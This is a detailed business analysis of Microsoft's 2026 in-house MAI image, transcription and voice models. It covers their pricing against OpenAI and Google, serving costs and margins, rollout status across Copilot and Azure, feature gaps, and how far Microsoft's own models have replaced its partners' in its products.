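MAI-Image-2 cost about half as much as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and a quarter as much as Gemini 3 Pro Image. Google's Imagen 4 Fast was cheaper, at two cents an image. A smaller OpenAI model was cheaper still, at 1.1 cents for medium quality, according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 1 mini*.

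The price comparison with OpenAI depends on which of OpenAI's quality settings matches MAI-Image-2, which has no quality settings. Microsoft used GPT Image 1.5 at high quality as the OpenAI model in a speed test it published on 14 April. MAI-Image-2 pictures cost a quarter as much as OpenAI's high-quality ones and the same as its medium-quality ones. The shop would have to compare pictures from both models to decide which setting is the right match.

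### What the price of a picture leaves out

MAI-Image-2 limited pictures to the total area of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel square, so they could be wider if they were less tall, up to 1,365 by 768. At 300 dots per inch, a common standard for print, the largest square picture is less than nine centimetres wide, which is enough for a web page but not for a poster. GPT Image 1.5 could make pictures 50% larger, for 5 cents at medium quality. Google's two newer Gemini models could make pictures of up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, for 15 cents with Flash and 24 cents with Pro. With Gemini 3 Pro Image, a picture cost 13.4 cents at either 1,024 by 1,024 or 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

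It could not edit pictures either, because it accepted only text. A furniture company that wanted to put its own photograph of a chair into a different room needed another model. GPT Image 1.5 and the Gemini models accepted pictures as input and charged extra for them, though Gemini 3 Pro Image charged only about a tenth of a cent per picture.

For large jobs, request limits may matter more than the time each picture takes. New MAI-Image-2 customers could be limited to nine requests a minute, with one picture per request. The shop's 10,000 pictures would take more than 18 hours at that rate, or just under two hours at the highest published limit of 90 a minute. OpenAI's limits for GPT Image 1.5 ranged from 5 to 250 pictures a minute, depending on the customer's account.

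Failed attempts can also cost more than the difference in list prices. The cost of a usable picture is the price per picture divided by the share of pictures the customer can use. If one MAI-Image-2 picture in four is good enough, each usable one costs 13.5 cents, slightly more than a high-quality GPT Image 1.5 picture that is right the first time. The customer also has to pay someone to look through the rejects.

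Google halved its prices for customers who submitted jobs in batches and could wait for the results. This brought Gemini 3.1 Flash Image down to 3.4 cents, the same as MAI-Image-2 at its standard rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to just under 2 cents. Microsoft's documentation listed only standard deployment for its image models.

MAI-Image-2's price was therefore "competitive" in April for buyers who needed finished, web-sized pictures made from text alone and delivered immediately. They paid Microsoft no more than they would have paid OpenAI for medium quality, and less than for any of the three Gemini models. An advertising agency that found MAI-Image-2 good enough to replace OpenAI's high setting could save three quarters of the cost.

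The claim was inaccurate for buyers who mostly wanted rough drafts, because OpenAI's low setting cost about a quarter as much as MAI-Image-2. Customers with large jobs and no deadline could get a lower price from Google. Those who needed editing or high resolution could not use MAI-Image-2.

### MAI-Image-2-Efficient and OpenAI's reply

Microsoft released a cheaper variant twelve days after the launch. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) lists the variant's price as $19.50 per million image tokens, 41 percent below MAI-Image-2, with text still at $5 per million. At 1,024 tokens each, pictures cost 2 cents and the shop's 10,000 pictures cost $200, the same as with Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

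Microsoft recommended the variant, which it also calls MAI-Image-2e, for product shots, website mock-ups and pictures with short headlines, and still recommended MAI-Image-2 for portraits and longer text. The product shop would therefore probably have wanted the cheaper model, while a publisher designing a cover with several lines of text might have paid the extra 1.4 cents for MAI-Image-2.

Microsoft also described the variant as four times more efficient than MAI-Image-2, a measure of how many pictures one GPU can make in a given time. Ganguly mistook this for a price cut and told developers that image output would cost about 75 percent less, but the actual reduction was smaller. At Ganguly's token count, 10,000 pictures would cost about $206, rather than the $87 implied by a 75 percent cut.

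Microsoft measured the variant as 22 percent faster than MAI-Image-2 and, on average, 40 percent faster than other leading models. But it ran the OpenAI model at high quality, which uses four times as many tokens as medium and therefore takes longer. The test does not show that the variant is faster than OpenAI's model at medium quality, which cost the same as MAI-Image-2.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-image-2, on 21 April, and Microsoft began selling it in Foundry the same day. *Introducing OpenAI's GPT-image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) listed it at $30 per million image tokens, lower than the $32 for GPT Image 1.5 and the $33 for Microsoft's own model. A customer comparing rates in Foundry might have concluded that OpenAI had become cheaper.

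WaveSpeed reported OpenAI's estimates for a square picture from GPT-image-2 as 0.6 cents at low quality, 5.3 cents at medium and 21.1 cents at high. The price per token had fallen by 6 percent, but medium and high pictures cost over 50 percent more than before because the new model used more tokens for them. A picture from MAI-Image-2 now cost about a third less than a medium one from GPT-image-2, although customers could still choose OpenAI's older GPT Image 1.5. GPT-image-2 also offered 4K resolution, which Microsoft's model did not.

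### Image prices from June to November

Microsoft's next models had a wider range of prices. The Microsoft figures in the table are again based on an assumed 1,024 tokens for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million image tokens | One picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 2 June | $47 | 4.8 cents |
| MAI-Image-2.5 Flash | 2 June | $19.50 | 2.0 cents |
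| MAI-Image-2.5 Pro | 23 July | $106 | 10.9 cents |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 4 September | $38 | 3.9 cents |
| MAI-Image-2.6 Flash | 4 September | $19 | 1.9 cents |

MAI-Image-2.5 cost 42 percent more than the April model, but it could edit pictures. Microsoft AI charged $8 per million tokens for pictures that customers supplied, the same as OpenAI. The Flash version cost less than half as much for new pictures and $1.75 per million tokens for text or supplied pictures. The size limit stayed at about a million pixels.

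With the Pro version, Microsoft AI was no longer competing only on low prices and aimed at customers who cared most about quality, such as designers of large advertising images. Pro cost more than three times as much as MAI-Image-2 but had the same size limit, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2026). A Pro picture cost about half as much as a high-quality one from GPT-image-2, but twice as much as a medium-quality one.

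The September models were cheaper again. *MAI-Image-2.6* (2026), a page from OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, lists MAI-Image-2.6 at $38 and its Flash version at $19. Customers could combine up to five pictures in one edit, such as to place a particular person and product in the same scene. Microsoft AI also raised the maximum resolution to "1.5K", so the largest pictures may use more tokens than assumed in the table.

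OpenAI changed the comparison within days by making its pictures use fewer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists the model with a version date of 8 September and the same $30 rate as GPT-image-2, but states that the older model's cost calculator does not apply to it. Segmind's *GPT Image 2.5 API*, a guide from another reseller, measured 443 tokens for a square picture at medium quality, down from 1,760, and 1,760 tokens at high quality, down from 7,028. At OpenAI's rate these pictures cost 1.3 cents and 5.3 cents, about a quarter of the GPT-image-2 price. The price at low quality did not change.

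By November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-Image-2.6, still at $30. A separate table in OpenAI's price list that month showed GPT-image-2 at $15, which is almost certainly the batch rate rather than a price cut. The standard rate was $30, and WaveSpeed noted that OpenAI charges half for batch processing. Microsoft's $38 for MAI-Image-2.6 should therefore be compared with OpenAI's $30, and only after converting both to a price per image.

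According to Segmind's figures, buyers satisfied with OpenAI's medium setting in September paid 1.3 cents an image, less than Microsoft charged even for MAI-Image-2.6 Flash. For buyers who would otherwise have needed OpenAI's high setting, at 5.3 cents, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 was cheaper at 3.9 cents.

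## Why Microsoft could charge little: the cost of running the models

Microsoft's list prices don't show how much it spends to run the models. Microsoft might charge little because the models are cheap to run or because it accepts a smaller profit on them.

### Price, serving cost and margin

The serving cost of a model is what the provider spends on chips, power and overhead to run it, excluding the cost of developing it. The provider's gross profit is the price minus the serving cost, and its gross margin is that profit as a share of the price.

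Here is an example with invented figures. A provider charges 36 cents to transcribe an hour of audio, and spends 16 cents on GPUs and 8 cents on everything else. It then switches to a model that does the same work with half the GPUs.

| Per hour of audio (invented figures) | Old model | New model, lower price | New model, same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 36 cents | 28 cents | 36 cents |
| GPUs | 16 cents | 8 cents | 8 cents |
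| Other serving costs | 8 cents | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| Gross profit | 12 cents | 12 cents | 20 cents |
| Gross margin | 33% | 43% | 56% |

Halving the GPU cost lowers the total serving cost by only a third, from 24 cents to 16, because the other costs stay the same. The provider can then cut its price by 8 cents and earn as much per hour as before, or keep the price and earn 8 cents more.

The provider may also use the model in its own products, where nobody pays by the hour. If its assistant transcribes 10 million hours of audio a month, the new model cuts the monthly bill from $2.4 million to $1.6 million. The provider can save this money whatever it charges outside customers.

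Microsoft has made claims about efficiency but has not published the serving cost of any of the three April models, so outsiders cannot calculate its margin on them.

### What Microsoft claimed about efficiency

All of these claims rest on Microsoft's own measurements.

| Claim | Compared with | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 needs about half the GPUs | Unnamed "leading alternatives" | None |
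| MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribes batches 2.5 times as fast | Azure Fast, Microsoft's own older service | None |
| MAI-Voice-1 makes 60 seconds of speech in one second on one GPU | Nothing | None |
| MAI-Image-2 makes pictures at least twice as fast | Its predecessor, according to VentureBeat | None, though Microsoft says it used data from real traffic |

The half-GPU claim matters most for the price. Moneypenny's footnote to it covers only accuracy on FLEURS, and another Microsoft page for developers credits the saving to the model's architecture and training data without giving measurements. Moneypenny wrote of half the GPU cost, while Suleyman told VentureBeat that the model needed half the GPUs. These can differ, since two old GPUs may cost less to run than one new one.

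Microsoft's claim about GPU use is most believable as a comparison with OpenAI's models. Microsoft could have run Whisper on its own machines, because anyone can download it, and it already ran OpenAI's models on Azure. It is unclear how Microsoft could have measured GPU use at ElevenLabs and Google, which offer their models as online services. A customer can time the answers but can't tell how many chips produced them.

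Nadella gave a more exact figure on Microsoft's quarterly earnings call on 29 April, saying that "early signals" showed a 67 percent increase in GPU efficiency with MAI-Transcribe-1 (Microsoft, 2026). If each GPU handles 67 percent more audio, the same work takes about 40 percent fewer GPUs (1/1.67 ≈ 0.60), which is a smaller saving than the half Microsoft had claimed at the launch. But the two figures may have different baselines. Nadella did not say what he was comparing MAI-Transcribe-1 with, and he may have meant the model Microsoft's products were already using.

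Microsoft's claim of 2.5 times the speed compares the model with another Microsoft service, so it doesn't show whether the model was faster than its rivals. Artificial Analysis did compare it with rivals, and found that MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribed about 69 seconds of audio per second, or an hour in 52 seconds, making it the fastest of the five most accurate models on its list. But speed doesn't necessarily make a service cheap to run, because a provider can split a recording among ten GPUs and return the transcript much sooner without saving any GPU time.

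The claim about MAI-Voice-1 dates from August 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Microsoft had not identified the GPU. Microsoft didn't identify it in the April announcements either. If the claim is right, a GPU kept busy for an hour would produce 60 hours of speech. At $22 per million characters and a normal pace of English narration, Microsoft would sell that speech for about $71, well above what an hour on one GPU usually costs. GPUs are idle for part of the day and Microsoft has other expenses, but the model was probably profitable at that price.

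### Three explanations for the low prices

Microsoft may have charged little because its models were efficient, because it wanted to attract developers, because it had built the models mainly to save money in its own products and could sell them cheaply as a sideline, or for some combination of these reasons.

The speed test and Nadella's figures suggest that the models are efficient. Microsoft also designs some of its own chips, and Suleyman told Semafor in June that models made to work with them could make Microsoft the cheapest company at the frontier. Nadella said on the July earnings call that MAI models delivered 40 percent more performance per watt on Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, but he did not give the basis for comparison. *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs*, from Windows Central, argued that Microsoft could charge developers less because it owned both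 the models and the cloud. Google also owns both, so this cannot by itself explain why Microsoft would be cheaper than Google.

Microsoft's prices did not closely follow its gains in speed, though. It charged as much for MAI-Transcribe-1 as for the slower Azure Fast. According to Microsoft AI, the June successor could transcribe an hour of audio in under 15 seconds. That is at least three times as fast as the April model, but the price did not change. Either the extra speed did little to lower the serving cost, or Microsoft kept the savings. Either way, it seems to have set the price based on competitors' prices, since OpenAI charged the same for its main transcription model.

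Suleyman more or less confirmed this when he called undercutting the other hyperscalers "a very conscious decision". VentureBeat pointed out that Microsoft could afford the low prices because it can spread the cost of developing a model across a very large number of business customers.

The temporary ten-cent price of MAI-Transcribe-2 is the best evidence that Microsoft set prices to win developers. Microsoft AI attributed this price to the model's speed and throughput, but the model will not become more expensive to run when the offer ends. A temporary price makes more sense as a way to get developers to try the service and build it into their software, after which switching takes some work.

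A shortage of computing capacity limited how low Microsoft could sensibly set its prices. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said in April that she expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. A GPU transcribing audio at a loss cannot also serve an Azure customer who would pay full price, so selling below cost would have meant losing that revenue too.

### The March memo and the cost of Copilot

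The first evidence for the third explanation is in the memos of 17 March, in which Nadella and Suleyman both said that Microsoft's own models should lower its cost of goods sold (COGS). Suleyman also told CNBC that his job over the next three to five years was to create "highly COGS-optimised" models for business use, as quoted in UC Today's *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption and Accelerate Agentic AI*.

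Copilot's pricing helps explain the concern. Microsoft sells the office version mostly for a fixed fee per user, so when a user asks more questions, the serving cost rises but the fee does not. Nadella said in April that Copilot queries per user had grown by nearly 20 percent in one quarter, and Hood named growing use of AI products as one reason for Microsoft's lower gross margin. A model that is cheaper to run would help even if no outside developer paid for it.

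Microsoft pays little for the right to use OpenAI's models, so most of the saving from replacing one in Copilot has to come from using fewer or cheaper chips. Hood told analysts in April that the intellectual property from Microsoft's partnerships was "obviously free to us for a long time", and a contract amendment two days earlier had ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. Microsoft's later Excel model can run on cheaper, older GPUs. Microsoft AI said that this "significantly" lowered the cost, but gave no figure.

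VentureBeat called the three April models the first tangible result of the promise in Suleyman's memo, and Suleyman presented their low cost as a strength. Cost also influenced which tools Microsoft's own employees could use. Semafor reported that Microsoft had told employees in some divisions that it would cut off their access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and wanted them to use GitHub Copilot. Microsoft made the decision partly because of token prices and partly to improve Copilot by using it. Some employees were unhappy with the decision, which they saw as a cost-cutting measure.

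"Cost reduction" is still too narrow a description of the whole project, because Suleyman's memo put frontier models first and the savings later.

The memo explains Microsoft's interest in efficient models better than it explains their low prices. Microsoft could have used MAI-Transcribe-1 to save money in Copilot and still charged outside customers twice what it did. Competition better explains the Foundry prices, and the lower serving cost probably made them easier for Microsoft to afford.

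### Investor pressure in April 2026

Microsoft had reason to talk about savings that spring. Its shares fell 23 percent in the first three months of 2026, according to Moneywise, while the Nasdaq index fell 7 percent. Kyle Levins, an analyst at the investment firm Harding Loevner, said there was concern that Microsoft 365 Copilot had not lived up to expectations.

Much of the fall in Microsoft's share price came on one day in January, when the shares dropped nearly 12 percent after the company published its quarterly results. The drop wiped out over $400 billion in market value, Futurism reported, even though revenue had grown 17 percent. Investors were worried about capital spending, which had risen 66 percent to a record $37.5 billion for the quarter.

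Spending was $31.9 billion in the following quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived equipment such as GPUs. Hood expected roughly $190 billion for all of 2026. Companies spread the expense of such equipment over the years they use it, so heavy spending in one year reduces margins for several more. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, told Hood on the April call that the gap between growth in this spending and growth in revenue made investors "a bit nervous".

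VentureBeat described the models as Suleyman's "first answer" to this pressure. That may be true of how Microsoft presented them, but the pressure cannot be why it began building them, because MAI-Voice-1 was already in Copilot in August 2025 and the Foundry version of MAI-Transcribe-1 is dated 23 January, before the worst of the fall. The launch did not resolve investors' concerns, since the shares were still down 16 percent for the year in early June, according to Semafor.

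### Savings that Microsoft has reported since

Nadella gave several efficiency figures on the April and July calls (Microsoft, 2026). The last column of the table converts them all to the same measure.

| Earnings call | Model | Nadella's figure | Reduction in GPU use or cost for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | MAI-Transcribe-1 | Efficiency up 67% | About 40% |
| 29 April | MAI-Image-2 | Efficiency up by as much as 260% | Up to 72% |
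| 29 July | MAI-Voice-2-Flash, in Dynamics 365 | GPU costs down 89% | 89% |
| 29 July | MAI-Image-2.5, in PowerPoint | GPU costs down by as much as 84% | Up to 84% |

Dynamics 365 is Microsoft's software for sales and customer service. These are large reductions, but each applies to one kind of task, and Nadella did not say how much Microsoft had been spending on it. If the original bill was small, even an 89 percent reduction would save little for a company of Microsoft's size.

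Neither Nadella nor Hood gave a dollar figure for savings from MAI models in their prepared remarks on either call, and outsiders cannot work one out from the company's overall results. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* shows that the cost of revenue rose 22 percent in January to March, while revenue rose 18 percent. The gross margin was 68 percent in that quarter, 67 percent in the next, and 68 percent again in July to September, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Gross profit grew more slowly than revenue over the year to July to September, so the margin was slightly lower than twelve months earlier.

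Microsoft's revenue from January to March was $82.9 billion. At that level, it would have to save about $830 million in a quarter to raise its gross margin by one percentage point. MAI models would be only one possible cause of such a rise. Nadella said in July that Microsoft had also quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads in the first seven months of 2026 by improving its chips, systems and software.

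When an analyst asked Hood in April why AI might become more profitable, she named usage-based pricing, the free intellectual property from partners, Microsoft's own hardware and general work on efficiency, but did not mention MAI models. A full account of the savings would also subtract the cost of building the models. Microsoft's operating expenses grew by 9 percent in January to March and 10 percent in April to June, partly because of spending on computing power, staff and data for research and development.

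Microsoft is also protecting its margin by charging heavy users more. It moved GitHub Copilot to usage-based billing in June, and Hood said that margins there improved during the quarter as a result. The number of Copilot customers using credits under such billing grew by more than 75 percent in July to September, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). With this billing, extra use brings in extra revenue whether the model is Microsoft's or OpenAI's.

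## Where the models ran: Foundry, Copilot and other products

Microsoft lowers its serving costs only where its products use its own models, and its statements conflict on how widely they did so by April 2026. On launch day, Moneypenny wrote that the three models were "already powering" Copilot, Bing, PowerPoint and Azure Speech, Microsoft's cloud speech service. Other accounts from the same day mention tests or gradual rollouts.

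### Five degrees of integration

The accounts are easier to compare with separate names for the stages a model goes through.

- Tested internally: engineers try the model in a product, but customers still get the old one.
- In phased rollout: the company switches some customers to the new model and adds more if nothing goes wrong.
- Powering a feature: the new model does the work for everyone who uses the feature.
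- In public preview: outside developers can use the model, but the supplier does not yet promise that it will be reliable.
- Generally available: the supplier considers the model finished and supports it fully.

The first three stages apply to Microsoft's own products and the last two to what it sells developers. A model can be further along in one group than in the other. Copilot had used MAI-Voice-1 since August 2025, but in April 2026 developers could still get it only as a preview.

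Microsoft warns in its documentation that its transcription models are in preview without a service-level agreement (a commitment on how reliably a service will run), and it does not recommend them for production workloads. But Moneypenny described both audio models as "designed for production use". A developer could sensibly build and test an app with them in April, but a hospital or an emergency line had good reason to wait.

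### Each product on 2 April 2026

| Product | Model | Most likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Voice mode | MAI-Transcribe-1 | Phased rollout |
| Copilot Audio Expressions and Podcasts | MAI-Voice-1 | Powering the features |
| Copilot image generation | MAI-Image-2 | Powering the feature |
| Teams | MAI-Transcribe-1 | Internal testing or a very early rollout |
| Bing | MAI-Image-2 | Phased rollout |
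| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2 | Phased rollout |
| Azure Speech | MAI-Transcribe-1 and MAI-Voice-1 | Public preview |
| Foundry | All three | Public preview |

None of the three was generally available.

The accounts differ most on how far Microsoft had rolled out MAI-Transcribe-1 in Copilot's Voice mode, in which people talk to the assistant. Moneypenny wrote that the model "drives" Voice mode's transcriptions and a new dictation feature, and Speech Technology Magazine's *Microsoft Launches MAI Models for Speech and Voice* also said it was "already powering" Voice mode. Microsoft AI described "phased rollouts" in Voice mode and Teams. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models in direct shot at OpenAI* and GeekWire said Microsoft was testing the model in both.

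All of these descriptions can be true during a phased rollout. If Microsoft had moved 5 percent of Voice mode users to the new model, for example, the model would be powering the feature for those users, and Microsoft would be testing it by comparing their results with everyone else's. "Phased rollout" is the most precise description, and it comes from the team that built the model.

Even that description may overstate the rollout in Teams. In June, Microsoft AI wrote that the model's successor was "now being integrated" into Teams. In July, Stan still described Microsoft as testing MAI-Transcribe-1 there, though this may repeat the April coverage. IT之家's *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, reports that Suleyman said Microsoft's transcription model would reach Teams "in the coming months". If a rollout in Teams had begun by 2 April,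 it had probably reached very few people.

The image model was furthest along in Copilot. Suleyman based his claim about its speed there on requests from real users, so Microsoft must have been running the model for a good number of them. In the same post, he described the rollouts in Bing and PowerPoint as "underway". Moneypenny's post supports this reading, because it says that Microsoft was "also implementing" the model in Copilot, Bing Image Creator and PowerPoint.

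"Already powering" was therefore accurate for several Copilot features, but premature for Bing and PowerPoint if it meant all their users. It was also an odd description of Azure Speech, where customers got an MAI model only if they specified it by name.

### How developers reached the models

Developers used the two audio models through Azure Speech. To transcribe an interview, a developer needed an Azure subscription and a Speech resource, an account for the service tied to one of Microsoft's data-centre regions. The developer sent the recording, a secret key and the name "mai-transcribe-1" to that resource and got the text back. The model identified the language automatically unless the developer specified it in advance.

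Developers sent MAI-Voice-1 text, either plain or with tags that set the emotion of a sentence, and received an audio file. They deployed MAI-Image-2 in Foundry, not through Azure Speech, and sent it descriptions through an API. Those without access to Foundry could apply through a form on Microsoft AI's website, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Expands In-House AI Push* (2026).

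The launch model cards show regional limits that the announcements left out. Microsoft AI required Speech resources for MAI-Transcribe-1 to be in East US or West US and offered MAI-Voice-1 only in Central US, Japan West and Sweden Central. No region had both models, so an app that used both needed two resources. A European company that had to keep customers' recordings in Europe could not use the transcription model.

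The other limit was language, because MAI-Transcribe-1 handled 25 languages but MAI-Voice-1 generated speech only in English. An app could transcribe a question in Turkish, but to speak the answer in Turkish, the developer would have used one of the more than 700 other voices in Azure Speech.

### Permission to copy a voice

Copying a person's voice took four steps, according to the model card for MAI-Voice-1.

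1. The customer applied to Microsoft for access.
2. If Microsoft approved, the customer could use the Personal Voice API.
3. The customer uploaded a recording in which the speaker consented, together with a sample of the voice.
4. The customer sent text, and the model read it in that voice.

Moneypenny gave the sample length as ten seconds, and the model card allowed up to 120. So little audio was enough because the model needed no further training on the new voice. The short sample is also the reason for the controls, since ten seconds of almost anyone's speech is easy to find online.

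The application lets Microsoft vet the customer, and the recorded consent covers the individual speaker. Microsoft's *Limited Access* requires customers to register and be approved for Personal Voice even to try the demonstration with their own recordings. In an older post about the feature, Microsoft listed dubbing for entertainment, voice assistants and game characters among the permitted uses. It also said that it adds a watermark to the speech, a hidden signal that identifies Azure as the source and shows which voice was used. The watermark should also apply to MAI-Voice-1, because Microsoft offered the model's copied voices through the same feature. It helps people check a suspicious recording afterwards but doesn't protect someone listening to a fraudulent call.

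### Live uses without live transcription

MAI-Transcribe-1 launched without three common features, all listed as unsupported in its model card: streaming (transcribing speech as it arrives), diarization (marking who is speaking) and contextual biasing (favouring a customer's own list of names and terms).

The same card recommends the model for live captions at webinars and for transcribing calls "in real time", so that call-centre staff can respond better to customers. Moneypenny advertised similar uses. Microsoft also promised "real-time integration" on a page about the model. The table compares some of the advertised uses with what the model could do.

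| Advertised use | What it needs | With MAI-Transcribe-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of recorded lectures | A finished recording | Yes |
| Searchable media archives | Finished recordings in bulk | Yes |
| Meeting transcripts | Speaker labels, if readers need to know who said what | Text only |
| Live captions | Streaming | Only by cutting the audio into pieces |
| Help for staff during a call | Streaming, and a way to tell caller from agent | Only in pieces, without labels |

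The card's solution for captions is to "chunk" the audio into very short recordings. With five-second pieces, the first word of each piece reaches the screen at least five seconds late, because the developer can't send a piece until it ends. An hour of speech also has 719 cuts, any of which can split a word. Two-second pieces reduce the delay but raise the number of cuts to 1,799 and give the model less surrounding speech for interpreting an unclear word.

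Chunking may be good enough for lecture captions, where a short delay does little harm, but it is a poor substitute for streaming in conversation. Microsoft's description of the model as suitable for real-time work was therefore misleading without the explanation in the model card.

Microsoft did supply the missing features, but in later models.

| Feature | MAI-Transcribe-1 (April) | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | MAI-Transcribe-2 Streaming (October) |
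|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | No | No | No | Yes |
| Speaker labels | No | No | Yes | No |
| Custom vocabulary | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Microsoft AI's *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026) appeared on 1 October, four weeks after MAI-Transcribe-2. Microsoft AI puts the streaming model's delay at about 128 milliseconds, excluding the time audio takes to travel over the internet. As of early December, none of these models offered all three features together.

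### A voice agent, step by step

A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation, such as an airline's automated telephone line. In one of Microsoft AI's sample recordings for MAI-Transcribe-1, a customer wants to move from a 10 p.m. flight to one before 6 p.m. With the April models, an agent could handle the request like this.

1. The customer speaks. When the customer pauses, the airline's software sends the recording to MAI-Transcribe-1 and gets back the request as text.
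2. The software passes the text to a language model, together with the airline's instructions and the customer's booking. The language model asks for a list of earlier flights, picks one that leaves at 4:40 p.m., and writes a reply offering it.
3. The software sends the reply to MAI-Voice-1, which turns it into speech, and plays the result to the customer.
4. The customer answers, and the software starts again.

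The language model does nearly all of the reasoning in the second step. If MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribes "6 p.m." correctly but the language model fails to use it, the agent will offer the wrong flight, even if its voice sounds very natural.

Microsoft AI described this arrangement under the heading "Voice Agents: The complete stack", but listed the parts as MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1 and "your chosen LLM" (large language model). Microsoft already sold its own small language models, the Phi family, but had not yet released its promised rival to OpenAI's large ones. The airline could have picked one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude from Foundry, and VentureBeat noted that developers would reach the MAI models through the same API they already used for those. An agent could therefore listen and speak using Microsoft's models while still relying on OpenAI's technology for the hardest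 part of the job.

kumar_rahul (2026), in *Microsoft’s New In‑House AI Models (MAI‑Transcribe, MAI‑Voice, MAI‑Image)*, a post by a Microsoft employee, told developers that they could now build speech, voice and image applications "without relying on external AI providers". This is true of an app that only transcribes or only reads aloud. It was true of the airline's agent only if a small model like Phi, or one of the airline's own, could handle the second step.

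Copilot's Voice mode divided the work in the same way. For users in the rollout, Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribed the question and another company's model usually answered it. Moneypenny described MAI-Transcribe-1 as connecting speech to "Copilot's language models", which in April came mainly from OpenAI.

In June, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* presented DuoAI, a demonstration in which a person talks with two agents at once. It said that the language model, the middle step, "is modular and can be swapped as needed". An airline, for example, may want a cheap model for simple changes and a stronger one for complaints. By November Microsoft also had MAI-Realtime-1, which takes in speech and produces speech directly. With that model, a customer could build a voice agent without OpenAI or a separate language model.

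### Sales outside Foundry

Moneypenny wrote in April that developers could get the models "exclusively on Foundry". Speech Technology Magazine reported that MAI-Transcribe-1 could also run on a customer's own premises, but the model card mentions only Azure.

The Foundry-only rule lasted about two months. On 2 June, Suleyman announced that the new MAI models would also be available through OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten, three companies that give developers access to AI models from many sources. OpenRouter's listing for MAI-Transcribe-1.5, *Microsoft* (2026), shows the same price as Azure. According to Microsoft AI, MAI-Transcribe-2 was available on OpenRouter when it launched on 3 September.

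Availability on OpenRouter gave Microsoft another sales channel but did little to make customers independent of Azure. OpenRouter describes MAI-Transcribe-1.5 as "powered by Azure AI Speech", so a recording sent through OpenRouter still ends up at Microsoft. It mainly benefits developers who already use OpenRouter and can try the model without setting up an Azure account. Those who must keep data inside the European Union gained less, since OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* says the September model is not available through its EU-only routing.

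### Speech and image features after April

By July Microsoft had expanded well beyond its April rollouts, though with newer models. Microsoft AI reported that Bing Image Creator was "100% in-house by default", using MAI-Image-2.5. The same model edited pictures in PowerPoint and had become the default for the main picture-editing functions in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. OneDrive users saved 26 percent more of their edits than before, and the time within which 95 percent of requests finish fell by about a quarter. The increase in saved edits suggests that people liked the results better, though Microsoft did not say how it made the comparison.

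MAI-Voice-2-Flash, a cheaper voice model, supplied the speech in Dynamics 365 Contact Center, software for building call-centre agents. Its customers include T-Mobile and EasyJet. Microsoft also added the model to Voice Live, an Azure service that connects the steps of a voice agent for developers.

The most demanding use was in Dragon Copilot, which helps doctors turn conversations with patients into medical notes. About 170,000 medical providers use it, and it had processed 28 million patient encounters in the previous quarter. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 replaced an older model in the product's multilingual workflow, so it handled only part of that total. In Microsoft's internal tests on multilingual recordings, the new model halved errors in transcription and language recognition for most of the languages. That is a large gain, but Microsoft did not publish the error rates themselves, and it matters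 a great deal to doctors whether the remaining errors are in drug names.

### Whose models answer in Copilot

Microsoft's models were handling tens of thousands of text prompts a week in Excel and Outlook by July, according to InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Bloomberg's figures. This was a small share of the total, because the office version of Copilot had 15 million paying users in March. If each had sent only one prompt a week, 50,000 prompts would have been a third of one percent of the total.

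Stan reported that Microsoft chose its own models where they were cheaper or made it easier to keep data in a particular country, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic. Nadella has since named Copilot Chat and PowerPoint as the next products to move some tasks to MAI models, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*.

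Microsoft also kept adding its partners' models. In September it brought Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat, where users can pick a model or let Copilot choose. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) described Microsoft's own models as "coming soon". Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) reported two more additions from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On 20 November, Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra for Copilot, including for drafts in Word and longer tasks in Copilot Cowork.

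| Feature | Whose model does the work | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | Microsoft's by default | July |
| Picture editing in PowerPoint and OneDrive | Microsoft's | July |
| Multilingual transcription in Dragon Copilot | Microsoft's | July |
| Text prompts in Excel and Outlook | Mostly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, some Microsoft's | July |
| Drafting in Word | OpenAI's or Anthropic's | November |
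| Longer tasks in Copilot Cowork | OpenAI's or Anthropic's | November |

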